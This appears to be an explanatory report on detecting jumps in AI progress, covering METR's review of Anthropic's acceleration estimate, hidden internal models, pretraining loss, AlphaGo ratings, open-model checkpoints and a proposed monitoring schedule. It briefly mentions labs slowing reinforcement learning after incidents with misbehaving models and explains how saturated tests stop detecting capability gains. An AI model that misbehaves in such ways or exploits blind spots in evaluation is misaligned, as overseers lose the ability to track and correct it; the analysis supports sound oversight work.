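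METR dated an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could start using it. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) calls this one of the most useful dates in the assessment. Mixing such dates with release dates can create a false jump and would exaggerate an acceleration. If models are usually released six weeks after employees get access, progress that took thirteen and a half months would seem to have taken twelve, and a true speed-up of 1.7 times would look like 1.9.

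METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the comparison period, which began in March 2024 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the earlier rate was about 15 points a year, the new one is about 28.5.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. The result also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. According to Brinsa, changing that assumption gave ratios from 1.1, which would hardly be an acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

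The assumption about task difficulty probably matters so much because the benchmarks are saturated. On Epoch AI's public index, a model that improves from 143 to 148 should raise its ARC-AGI score from 38% to 63%, but one that improves from 160 to 165 should raise it only from 95.5% to 98.4%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. The estimated distance between the strongest models therefore depends partly on how hard the analyst assumes tasks get. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

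The ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gain and make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In that case, the rivals' scores overstated their models' abilities in the years when OpenAI held most of the records, so the old pooled trend was too steep and 1.4 is too low. Slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 would also inflate the 1.9, because the ratio compares the new rate with the old one.

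METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team agreed with this judgment, which was based partly on evidence that isn't public.

### A jump, an acceleration or both

Anthropic had concluded in June that its trend shifted upward once, with Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old rate. Scores of models from the following months can be used to test this, because the scores expected after a single jump and under a lasting acceleration grow further apart over time. The table shows how many points three simplified histories are above the old trend of 15 points a year on later dates. All three start on that trend on October 1, 2025.

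| Date | Progress at 1.9 times the old rate from October | A single 5.8-point jump on February 24 | A 7-point jump on February 24, then 1.63 times the old rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 5, 2026 | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| February 24 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| June 9 | 9.3 | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| October 29 | 14.5 | 5.8 | 13.4 |

The 5.8 points are how far Mythos Preview was above the trend when it was announced. The slope of 1.63 is dprkay's, and the 7-point jump is made up.

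In June, the first two histories differ by 3.5 points, while the 95% interval for Mythos 5, the model that Anthropic's conclusion rested on, was 8 points wide. By late October they differ by almost 9 points, which is large enough to see. METR thought a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump because of Anthropic's internal models, which fill in the later part of the chart. Mowshowitz compares METR's estimate of 1.9 with one of about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card and attributes the increase to the additional internal models.

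The internal models can't do the same for the third history. From the day of its jump onwards, the third history is never more than 1.6 points from steady acceleration, which is about the error in one good score. The two differ clearly only before the jump. If the rate of progress had nearly doubled in October, Claude Opus 4.6 should have scored almost five points above the old trend when it came out on February 5. In its April analysis, Anthropic fitted a single straight line to its models up to and including Opus 4.6, which favors a jump. But a high score for Opus 4.6 would have pulled that line up.

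dprkay expects that there was both a substantial jump at Mythos and a moderate acceleration from using it inside the company. Since researchers need time to get used to a better model and to train its successors, dprkay also tried delaying the change of slope until ten weeks after staff got the early version of Mythos Preview. The later slope then came out at 1.69 times the earlier one. dprkay's own guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. The same post allows that the whole pattern may be noise.

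Data on the compute used to train each model would help here, because they should show whether a jump came from one unusually large training run. METR saw such data and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. As dprkay notes, METR could have meant only the change in slope, in which case scale could still have caused a jump. Without such a jump, it's hard to explain why Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced.

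METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. These other factors matter for the shape of the curve, because a speed-up from hiring could have begun months before any model was good enough to contribute much.

### What METR could not publish or do

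Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose when a finding depended on redacted information. The withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing it might not have settled the argument, because METR says much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

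METR also worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so any mistake Anthropic made in testing a model would carry over into METR's estimate. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

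There is still some reason to trust the result. Mowshowitz points out that METR's evaluators had not expected a substantial acceleration and changed their view. They were also free to choose their methods and state their conclusions.

### How far ahead the internal models were

Jacob Brinton used the same kind of data to calculate the daily gap between the models available to Anthropic's staff and those available to the public. The gap averaged about 5 AECI points from late February to late September 2026. That is four months of progress at the old rate of 15 points a year, or about two months at the new rate of 28.5. The new rate is better for estimating how long ago Anthropic had a model as good as the one the public was using, because the company was progressing at that rate when the gap opened. Using the old rate compares the gap with past progress, as a trend excess does.

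An average hides how much the gap moved. Anthropic's published scores are enough to reconstruct it for the spring, if Opus 4.6 was on the old trend line and staff had Mythos Preview from February 24:

| Period in 2026 | Best public Anthropic model | Mythos Preview's lead in AECI points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 24 to April 15 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1 |
| April 16 to May 27 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.5 |
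| May 28 to June 8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 |

The gap averages about 6 points over these fifteen weeks, or 5.4 if the version that staff used before April 7 was 1.6 points weaker than the final one. It shrank with every release, and would have closed on June 9, when the public got Fable 5, unless staff already had a better model. Outsiders therefore know least about current capability just before a release. In early April, Anthropic's public record lacked more than six months of progress at the old rate.

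Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026 and covering February to July, described another unreleased model, called Model 2. It was only about 1.5 AECI points ahead of the company's public models, or five weeks of progress at the old rate, but its lead was larger on research tasks. A lab that trains a model mainly to help its own researchers could make a large jump in research ability and barely raise the model's score on an index that averages hundreds of benchmarks.

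Research ability was also the hardest to measure. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. When nearly all models pass a test, it can't distinguish between them, so these tests could no longer detect a jump.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using figures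 from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Outsiders could not tell from the public report alone how close the estimate was to two.

### What pretraining loss measures

Both companies have published loss curves, which provide a record of progress that doesn't rely on benchmarks. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the pace of progress in predicting text is key to understanding advances in AI.

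In pretraining, a model reads text in small pieces called tokens, usually a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss depends on the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that it gave to the tokens that really came next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2, meaning it is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to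 about 45%.

OpenAI's loss curve seems to break sharply in February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. But one large improvement in pretraining in early 2026 could have produced the same result, because a bent line shows a sudden drop in loss as a steeper slope.

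The older part of the curve wasn't smooth either. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. GPT-4.5 came two years after GPT-4, and its loss was only 0.034 lower. A straight line fitted to those years averages the large early drop with the slower decline that followed.

The dates on the curve are also rough. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) shows OpenAI's models by release or evaluation date, ending with GPT-6.2 Astra and one internal model. Released models finished pretraining before their release dates, and the gap can vary between models. The internal model is presumably dated by its evaluation, which would make it look early beside the released ones, but Cotra and colleagues left it out of their fit.

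### What loss misses

Kaplan, who answered OpenAI with Anthropic's own curve, considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists Kaplan's examples of how much reinforcement learning can add with little or no change in the loss:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
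| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months after the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 10 points higher, which matches a rate of 15 points a year. Anthropic's models therefore improved at an ordinary pace over that period, while their loss hardly changed.

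The OpenAI models are a more serious problem for finding jumps in a loss curve. o1, one of the first reasoning models, had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher, equal to a full year's progress. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A researcher with every pretraining measurement OpenAI ever made would have missed the jump that came with reasoning models.

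In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among reasoning models that anyone can download and that have equal loss, scores on the ECI rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether loss was measured on code or web text. On that estimate, about half of progress would continue even if loss stopped improving. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading labs' closed models.

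The error can also go the other way. According to the fit by Cotra and colleagues, by September 2026 OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times as fast as before for half a year. Yet GPT-6 Astra, released that month, was almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line. Either the faster fall in loss produced only ordinary benchmark gains, or the benefit had not yet reached a public model. Pachocki's post favors the second explanation, because it reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun producing groundbreaking mathematics.

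Labs can also change the number without making a better model. oaoage reports Anthropic's warning that how a lab assembles its training data or formats the test text affects the result. OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of training. If it pretrained on much more code, the loss on that test would fall faster than the model's general ability grew. Because each company uses its own code and text, Anthropic considers only the slopes of the two curves comparable, not their levels.

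### OpenAI's record of completed research tasks

OpenAI has published a measure closer to the work its researchers do. In November 2026 it estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The series follows calendar dates rather than model releases, so it can show the effect of an internal model as soon as staff start using it.

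The doubling doesn't mean that the agents became twice as capable. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so equal improvements in ability change it by different amounts at different levels. The average rate also depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. OpenAI reported a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If agents did only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from none of the work to 39% of it, the average would rise from 25% to 46% with both rates unchanged. As researchers come to trust their agents more, they may also give them harder tasks, which would hide a real gain.

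The figure also differs greatly from METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds about half the time. OpenAI's October rate implies a 50% success point of roughly two to four hours on its own research tasks, whereas METR estimated in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real research requests often lack, so outsiders can't use METR's scale to tell whether the 46% was ahead of trend.

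The March and October figures, like those from any two releases seven months apart, cannot show whether the rate climbed a little each week or jumped when staff received a new model.

### Who chooses the data points

Internal dates are better than release dates for judging when a capability arrived, but labs choose their timing too. A lab opens a new model to most of its employees when it thinks the model is worth using, much as it releases one to the public when it thinks customers will want it. Earlier checkpoints and disappointing models are still missing from the data. If staff received a new model every two months while the lab gained a steady 28.5 points a year, METR's chart would still rise in steps of almost 5 points.

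The lab also defines what each chart measures. Anthropic builds the AECI mostly from its own benchmarks, and OpenAI chose the code for its loss test and decides what counts as a completed task. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls the August report a moderately positive update because Anthropic disclosed much that it didn't have to, though he presumes the company isn't silently leaving out the worst.

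A committee of the British Parliament wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to try to find out what METR had redacted. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted report, even to the committee. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Outsiders can redraw METR's chart with different trend lines, as dprkay did, but they can't recalculate its scores.

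## Dense records that exist: AlphaGo and open training checkpoints

Outsiders may never get the scores behind METR's chart. In a few older or smaller cases, though, developers later published the data points the public had missed, so we can check what happened to an apparent jump once those points were included.

### AlphaGo

Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, announced on January 27 that a Google DeepMind program had beaten Fan Hui, the European Go champion. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-size board without a handicap, which people had thought was at least ten years away. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, rated the program at 3,140 on the Elo scale and Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier programs, at 1,929. A lead of 230 points on this scale means winning about 79% of games.

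To convert a gap of 1,211 points into years ahead of trend, we need to know how fast earlier programs had been improving, and the record of that is poor. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* reports a warning from David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, that early ratings are unreliable because programs seldom played in human tournaments. Chess programs, by contrast, had a public rating list, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* shows a jump of only four years, in 2008, that stands out from otherwise regular progress.

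The announcement was also late, coming 110 days after AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui ended on October 9, 2015. One expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) thought superhuman play was probably within reach, but ranked IBM's chess computer Deep Blue higher on absolute performance because it had beaten the best human player. That expert was judging a version of AlphaGo more than three months old. In March 2016 a newer version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

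DeepMind filled in more of the record in October 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated four versions on one scale:

| Version | Result | Date | Elo rating | Gain per month since the previous version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 | October 2015 | 3,144 | |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | March 2016 | 3,739 | 119 |
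| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | January 2017 | 4,858 | 112 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | October 2017 (publication) | 5,185 | 36 |

The ratings of the first three versions fall almost on a straight line, although the matches had looked like a series of sudden jumps. If the internal program improved at a steady pace between the first two matches, it had gained about 430 points by the day of the announcement, enough to beat the announced version in more than nine games out of ten.

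AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, which was a large advance in method, but judged by its publication date, its rating rose more slowly than before. At the earlier pace of 112 points a month, its 327-point gain over Master would have taken three months. DeepMind published it nine months after the Master games, so by AI Impacts' formula it was six months late. But the training run ended before publication, and if it ended in April 2017, AlphaGo Zero was on trend.

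The published ratings start with the Fan Hui version, so they add no detail about the first jump. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that AlphaGo contained little new AI but "broke trends on Go performance". The wiki's author asks whether there was also a jump inside DeepMind, and how many versions the team tried and dropped. Answering that would require dated ratings from before the match.

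Hardware explains part of the gap, however. DeepMind ran the same program on different numbers of graphics processors. It rated 2,181 with one, only 252 points above Crazy Stone, and 3,140 with 176. About four fifths of the 1,211-point gap between the larger version and Crazy Stone came with the extra hardware. The comparison is rough, since the hardware tests allowed two seconds a move and the main tournament five, and Crazy Stone ran on just 32 ordinary processors. Still, a plot of Go strength against computing power instead of date would have shown a much smaller jump.

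### AlphaGo Zero's training curve

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. DeepMind saved a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps, or about every six minutes, for a total of 700 in a three-day run. Each new checkpoint played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. An equally strong checkpoint would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time. A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, so DeepMind could notice gains of roughly that size. The versions the public saw were 300 to 1,100 points apart.

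Silver and colleagues describe the learning as smooth throughout. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had taken several months to train. In a second, 40-day run with a larger network, it overtook Master after 21 days, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. DeepMind had needed ten months to get from AlphaGo Lee's level to Master's.

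This smooth curve describes one fixed design. The researchers also compared designs by training four networks on the same games. Switching to a residual network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the network that selects moves with the one that evaluates positions added about 600 more. Each gain equaled about five months of progress at AlphaGo's usual pace.

Master already used both changes, and their gains add up to roughly the 1,119 points that separate it from AlphaGo Lee. The seemingly steady gain over the ten months between those two versions may therefore have come largely in two jumps. The comparison has no dates, so it can't show whether DeepMind's best program ever rose by 600 points in a week.

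AlphaGo Zero also learned individual skills unevenly. Ladders, capture sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

The ratings of the strongest versions are the least certain because they rest on games between programs. The researchers included the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches in the calculation, since AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". Master's 60 straight wins show that it was far stronger than its human opponents, but not by how much.

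### Language models with published checkpoints

Some developers of open language models publish checkpoints from training. The spacing between checkpoints varies widely, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026), *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describe. Model sizes are given in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model family | Published checkpoints |
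| --- | --- |
| Pythia | 154 per model: at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 steps to 143,000 |
| OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters) | 267, at least one every 1,000 steps |
| Olmo 3 (7 billion) | One about every 4 billion tokens |
| LLM360 Amber (7 billion) | 360, numbered in order rather than by training step |
| SmolLM3 | One every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens |
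| Apertus (8 billion) | One about every 210 billion tokens |

Whether a change looks sudden depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on a grammar test where guessing scores 50%. The model's score rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. That stretch is 1.4% of the run, so the rise looks almost vertical on a chart of the whole run. If the checkpoints were as far apart as Apertus's, the entire rise would come before the first one.

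Pythia's developers saved checkpoints more often at the start of training, and six of them fall within the stretch. The stretch covers five doublings of the training data, which is more than a quarter of a chart whose axis counts doublings. An OLMo model of the same size improved in stages, gaining at 2 billion and 4 billion tokens and leveling off near 33 billion.

The choice of axis can also make a slow change look abrupt if it comes late in training, because an axis of doublings squeezes the end of the run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for reporting sharp changes only after rescaling their axes in this way. Its experiment used a model with 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Several statistical measures changed abruptly when the model's output went from fragments to real words.

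In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed sharp changes with much denser data. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size from different random starting values and 154 checkpoints per run. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, they measured the probability that a model gave to the correct next token. This probability can rise by any amount, so a pass mark couldn't create a false jump. It stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

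Language models of this kind use attention to pick out which earlier tokens matter for the next one. To test what caused the jumps, the team also copied attention patterns from the checkpoint just after a jump into the one just before it, and the earlier checkpoint gained most of the missing ability. In separate experiments with artificial puzzles, making the puzzle longer without changing the rule to be learned turned smooth learning into a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement.

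Even in this record, neighboring checkpoints are 1,000 steps (0.7% of training) apart for most of the run, so an apparent jump between two of them could be a gradual rise over those steps.

In the same experiment, progress looked more gradual across model sizes. Some small models learned the number task and others of the same size never did, depending on their starting values. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models of each size learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Training ten models at each size shows that the chance of success rises with size. Someone who trained only one at each size might see a failure followed by a success and conclude that the ability appears suddenly at a certain size.

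*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) includes the older claim that the ability to do arithmetic from a few examples appears suddenly at 13 billion parameters. Checking this claim in the same way would take many training runs at each of several sizes, which is far more expensive for large models.

The timing of these changes is partly random, but their order is fairly regular. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested ten models from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks. They used about 20 checkpoints per model and recorded the first at which the model got 80% of a task right. The order in which models reached that mark on the tasks had an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, where 1 would be an identical order. The models learned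 copying first, and multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning late.

The agreement was much weaker when the researchers set the mark relative to each model's own best score. The study was designed to measure the order of changes, and its twenty checkpoints are too few to show whether each change was sharp. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could run such tests during training to see whether a model is gaining abilities ahead of schedule. The researchers also predicted how a model's accuracy on a combined task would develop without testing it on that task, using its internal representations and its results on other tasks. The predictions accounted for about 70% to 80% of the variation.

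Many sharp changes can add up to a smooth curve. If a test covers 1,000 skills and a model learns each one instantly at a random moment, each skill adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the score. Baherwani and colleagues think this is how loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, warns that safety tests of an intermediate checkpoint offer limited assurance about the finished model, because a little more training can add an ability. The review also notes that the mechanisms behind an ability may develop gradually even when the behavior appears suddenly, so examining a model's internals could give earlier notice than testing its behavior.

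### Training steps, model size and calendar time

The sharp changes in these studies appear as training steps or model size increase, whereas claims about the AI frontier are about change over calendar time. A change that is sudden on one of these axes can be gradual or invisible on another.

Every new language model has to learn grammar early in its training. That may be a sharp change within the run, but it doesn't advance the frontier, because the previous model had already learned grammar. Most of AlphaGo Zero's curve was similar. It took 21 days to match Master, and only the remaining 19 days improved on DeepMind's record. When an ability is new to the frontier, a lab will usually release the model after the change is complete, so the public doesn't see the intermediate stages.

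A smooth training run can also produce a jump in a lab's best score over time. The 327 points that AlphaGo Zero gained over Master in those 19 days equal about three months of progress at the earlier pace. For a larger, hypothetical example, suppose a lab that normally gains 15 points a year starts a 60-day run. The new model passes the lab's old one on day 50 and finishes 15 points above it, so the lab makes a year's progress in ten days. Even if each hourly checkpoint in those ten days were only about 0.06 points better than the last, a plot of the lab's best score by date would show a jump.

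Model size can also turn a gradual change into a sudden one. Baherwani and colleagues sampled five sizes, but a lab picks one size for each run. If an ability becomes reliable over a range of sizes, a lab that skips that range gains the ability all at once, while a lab that scales up in small steps gains it unevenly over several releases. This is one way Claude Mythos Preview's apparent size could have produced its lead.

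Evidence from open models applies to frontier models only by analogy. The largest model in these studies has 13 billion parameters, and the jumps that Baherwani and colleagues confirmed were in models with fewer than half a billion. The tasks were also elementary. Frontier models are far larger, and people give them work that takes hours. The studies cover mainly pretraining, so they miss the gains from reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero's curve covers reinforcement learning, but only for one game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

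Performance on long tasks could rise more gradually or more suddenly than performance on simple ones. In Liu and colleagues' data, models mostly learned tasks that combined several skills no earlier than the individual skills. A day of software work draws on dozens of abilities. Performance on it might rise gradually as a model acquires them one by one, or stay near zero until the model acquires the last one.

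## What measurement would settle a claim of discontinuity

AlphaGo Zero's learning curve is informative because DeepMind saved a checkpoint every six minutes and tested each one the same way. A lab could keep a similar record of its best models, with a score every month. The record would have to meet six requirements to settle whether the lab's progress had jumped.

### Six requirements

The scores have to come on a fixed schedule so that the lab can't choose when they appear. For example, the lab could test the models its staff are using on the first of each month, whether or not anything has changed. Outside testers can't offer this. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures public models as its limited capacity allows, so it may test a model long after release or skip it.

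The record also has to cover every model above a stated level of internal use, including those the lab later abandoned. METR's rule for Anthropic, which counted a model once most employees could use it, would work as that level. Leaving out abandoned models makes the lab look better and also makes the scatter of the remaining scores around the trend too small, so an analyst who estimates the error from that scatter will set the threshold for a jump too low.

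Analysts should date every model by the same kind of event, and public release is a poor choice because a company can reverse it. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* estimates the average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models at about 5 AECI points, or 5.4 after accounting for a period when Anthropic had rolled back Claude Fable 5. Labs should therefore record when staff got each model, when the public got it and when anyone lost access, and analysts should use the staff date for the whole trend.

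Settling a claim of discontinuity requires a test that stays the same and has enough hard tasks that the last model in the record still fails many of them. Changing the test midway can leave older models without comparable scores. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it recalculated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 earlier models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and testing the oldest, such as GPT-3, would have required major changes to the testing software. A lab that replaces its test should run both versions on several older models, which means keeping those models usable.

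Pretraining loss has the same weakness. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even when the model has not become worse. The curve is nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and an uncorrected tokenizer change could have hidden some progress.

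Repeated runs are necessary to estimate the error, but they can't remove all of it. METR usually gives a model eight attempts at each task. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) reported that the true time horizon could often be half or twice the estimate, mainly because a different selection of about 230 tasks would give a different answer. More attempts at the same tasks don't reduce that error. But two models tested on the same tasks share much of it, so it partly cancels when an analyst compares them.

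*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this by reanalyzing METR's data with different treatments of the human completion times. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, a possibility that remains untested.

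Finally, analysts have to fix the trend and the threshold before they see the scores, because the choice of trend can change the size of the apparent jump. In January 2026 METR's Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and that the higher figure allowed for a possible recent speed-up. A few weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 73 days earlier. Opus 4.6 came more than five months early at the long-run rate of slightly under two doublings a year, but less than three months early at the recent rate of one doubling every four months.

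The threshold also has to rise with the number of checks. An analyst who checks every month and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per year has to raise the earlier threshold of 4.2 points to about 5.6 points, or four and a half months of progress.

### A worked schedule

Suppose a lab has been gaining 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, and each score again has an error of 1.5 points. A new model then scores unusually high. This may be a one-time jump of 6.25 points, equal to five months of progress at the old rate, or the rate may have doubled to 2.5 points a month. How many monthly snapshots does an analyst need to tell the two apart?

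Let the event fall halfway between two snapshots, with n snapshots on each side. The analyst fits one straight line to the scores before the event and another to the scores after it. The vertical gap between the lines on the day of the event estimates the jump, and the difference between their slopes estimates the change in monthly gain. If s is the error in one score, the standard errors of these estimates are

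jump: s × √(2/n + 6n/(n² − 1))

change in monthly gain: s × √(24/(n(n² − 1)))

An estimate counts as a detection if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The formulas then give these chances of detection:

| Snapshots on each side | Five-month jump | Doubling of the rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 68% | 13% |
| 4 | 82% | 26% |
| 5 | 90% | 46% |
| 6 | 95% | 69% |
| 7 | 97% | 88% |
| 8 | 99% | 97% |

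The analyst needs four snapshots on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the jump, and seven for the same chance of detecting the doubling in the rate. With only four, the analyst would miss a doubling three times out of four, so seeing no change in the rate is very weak evidence that it stayed the same.

It is hard to shorten the wait after the event. Two years of earlier snapshots would reduce it only from seven months to six, because most of the remaining uncertainty is in the new line. Weekly snapshots would reduce it to about four months if their errors were independent. Better tests help less than one might expect. If g is the change in monthly gain, the number of snapshots needed on each side for a change in rate is roughly

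n ≈ 5.7 × (s ÷ g)^(2/3)

so halving the error cuts the number by only a little more than a third.

The calculation assumes that the rate changed on the day of the event. If the rate had instead doubled five months earlier, the lab would be 6.25 points above the old trend on the day of the event without any jump. Five of the seven earlier snapshots would already be on the faster path, so the two fitted lines would show a jump of only half a point and about a fifth of the real speed-up, and the analyst would conclude that little had changed.

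Twelve monthly snapshots before the event would solve this, because seven of them would predate any doubling of the rate and establish the old trend. The last one, taken two weeks before the event, would then settle the matter almost by itself. The lab would be on the old trend if a jump was coming, but 5.6 points above it if the rate had doubled five months earlier. Seven monthly snapshots after the event would complete the schedule.

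Different claims need different parts of this record:

| Claim | Data it needs | In this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jump in level | Scores from both sides of the event, on the same test and with the same kind of date | Four monthly snapshots on each side |
| Acceleration | An old rate from before any possible change, and enough later models to measure the new rate | 12 monthly snapshots before and seven after |
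| Speed of onset | Dated scores from inside the gap, including checkpoints | Weekly scores, each an average of about four independent tests |

The last row comes from comparing a gain of 6.25 points spread evenly over four weeks with the same gain made in a single day. If that day falls near the middle of the four weeks, the two cases can differ by as little as 3.1 points at one weekly snapshot and 1.6 at two others. With an error of 1.5 points, an analyst would mistake the gradual rise for a sudden one about one time in five. Averaging four independent tests of each checkpoint lowers this to about one in a hundred.

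The lab would also have to record its own decisions to slow down. Otherwise, a deliberate pause after a jump could look like proof that no acceleration had followed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents with misbehaving models.

### When more snapshots don't help

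A test stops measuring models well before they get full marks. On Epoch AI's curve, if a model answers a fraction p of N tasks correctly and the benchmark has slope α, luck alone produces an error in the model's capability of about

1 ÷ (α × √(N × p × (1 − p)))

For a hypothetical benchmark with 100 tasks and ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the standard error of the capability estimate is 0.95 points for a model that scores 50%, 2.2 points at 95% and 4.8 points at 99%. A model that scores 99% would need about 25 times as many tasks to be measured as precisely as one that scores 50%. Monthly testing of a model that passes nearly every task would therefore produce frequent measurements that are mostly noise.

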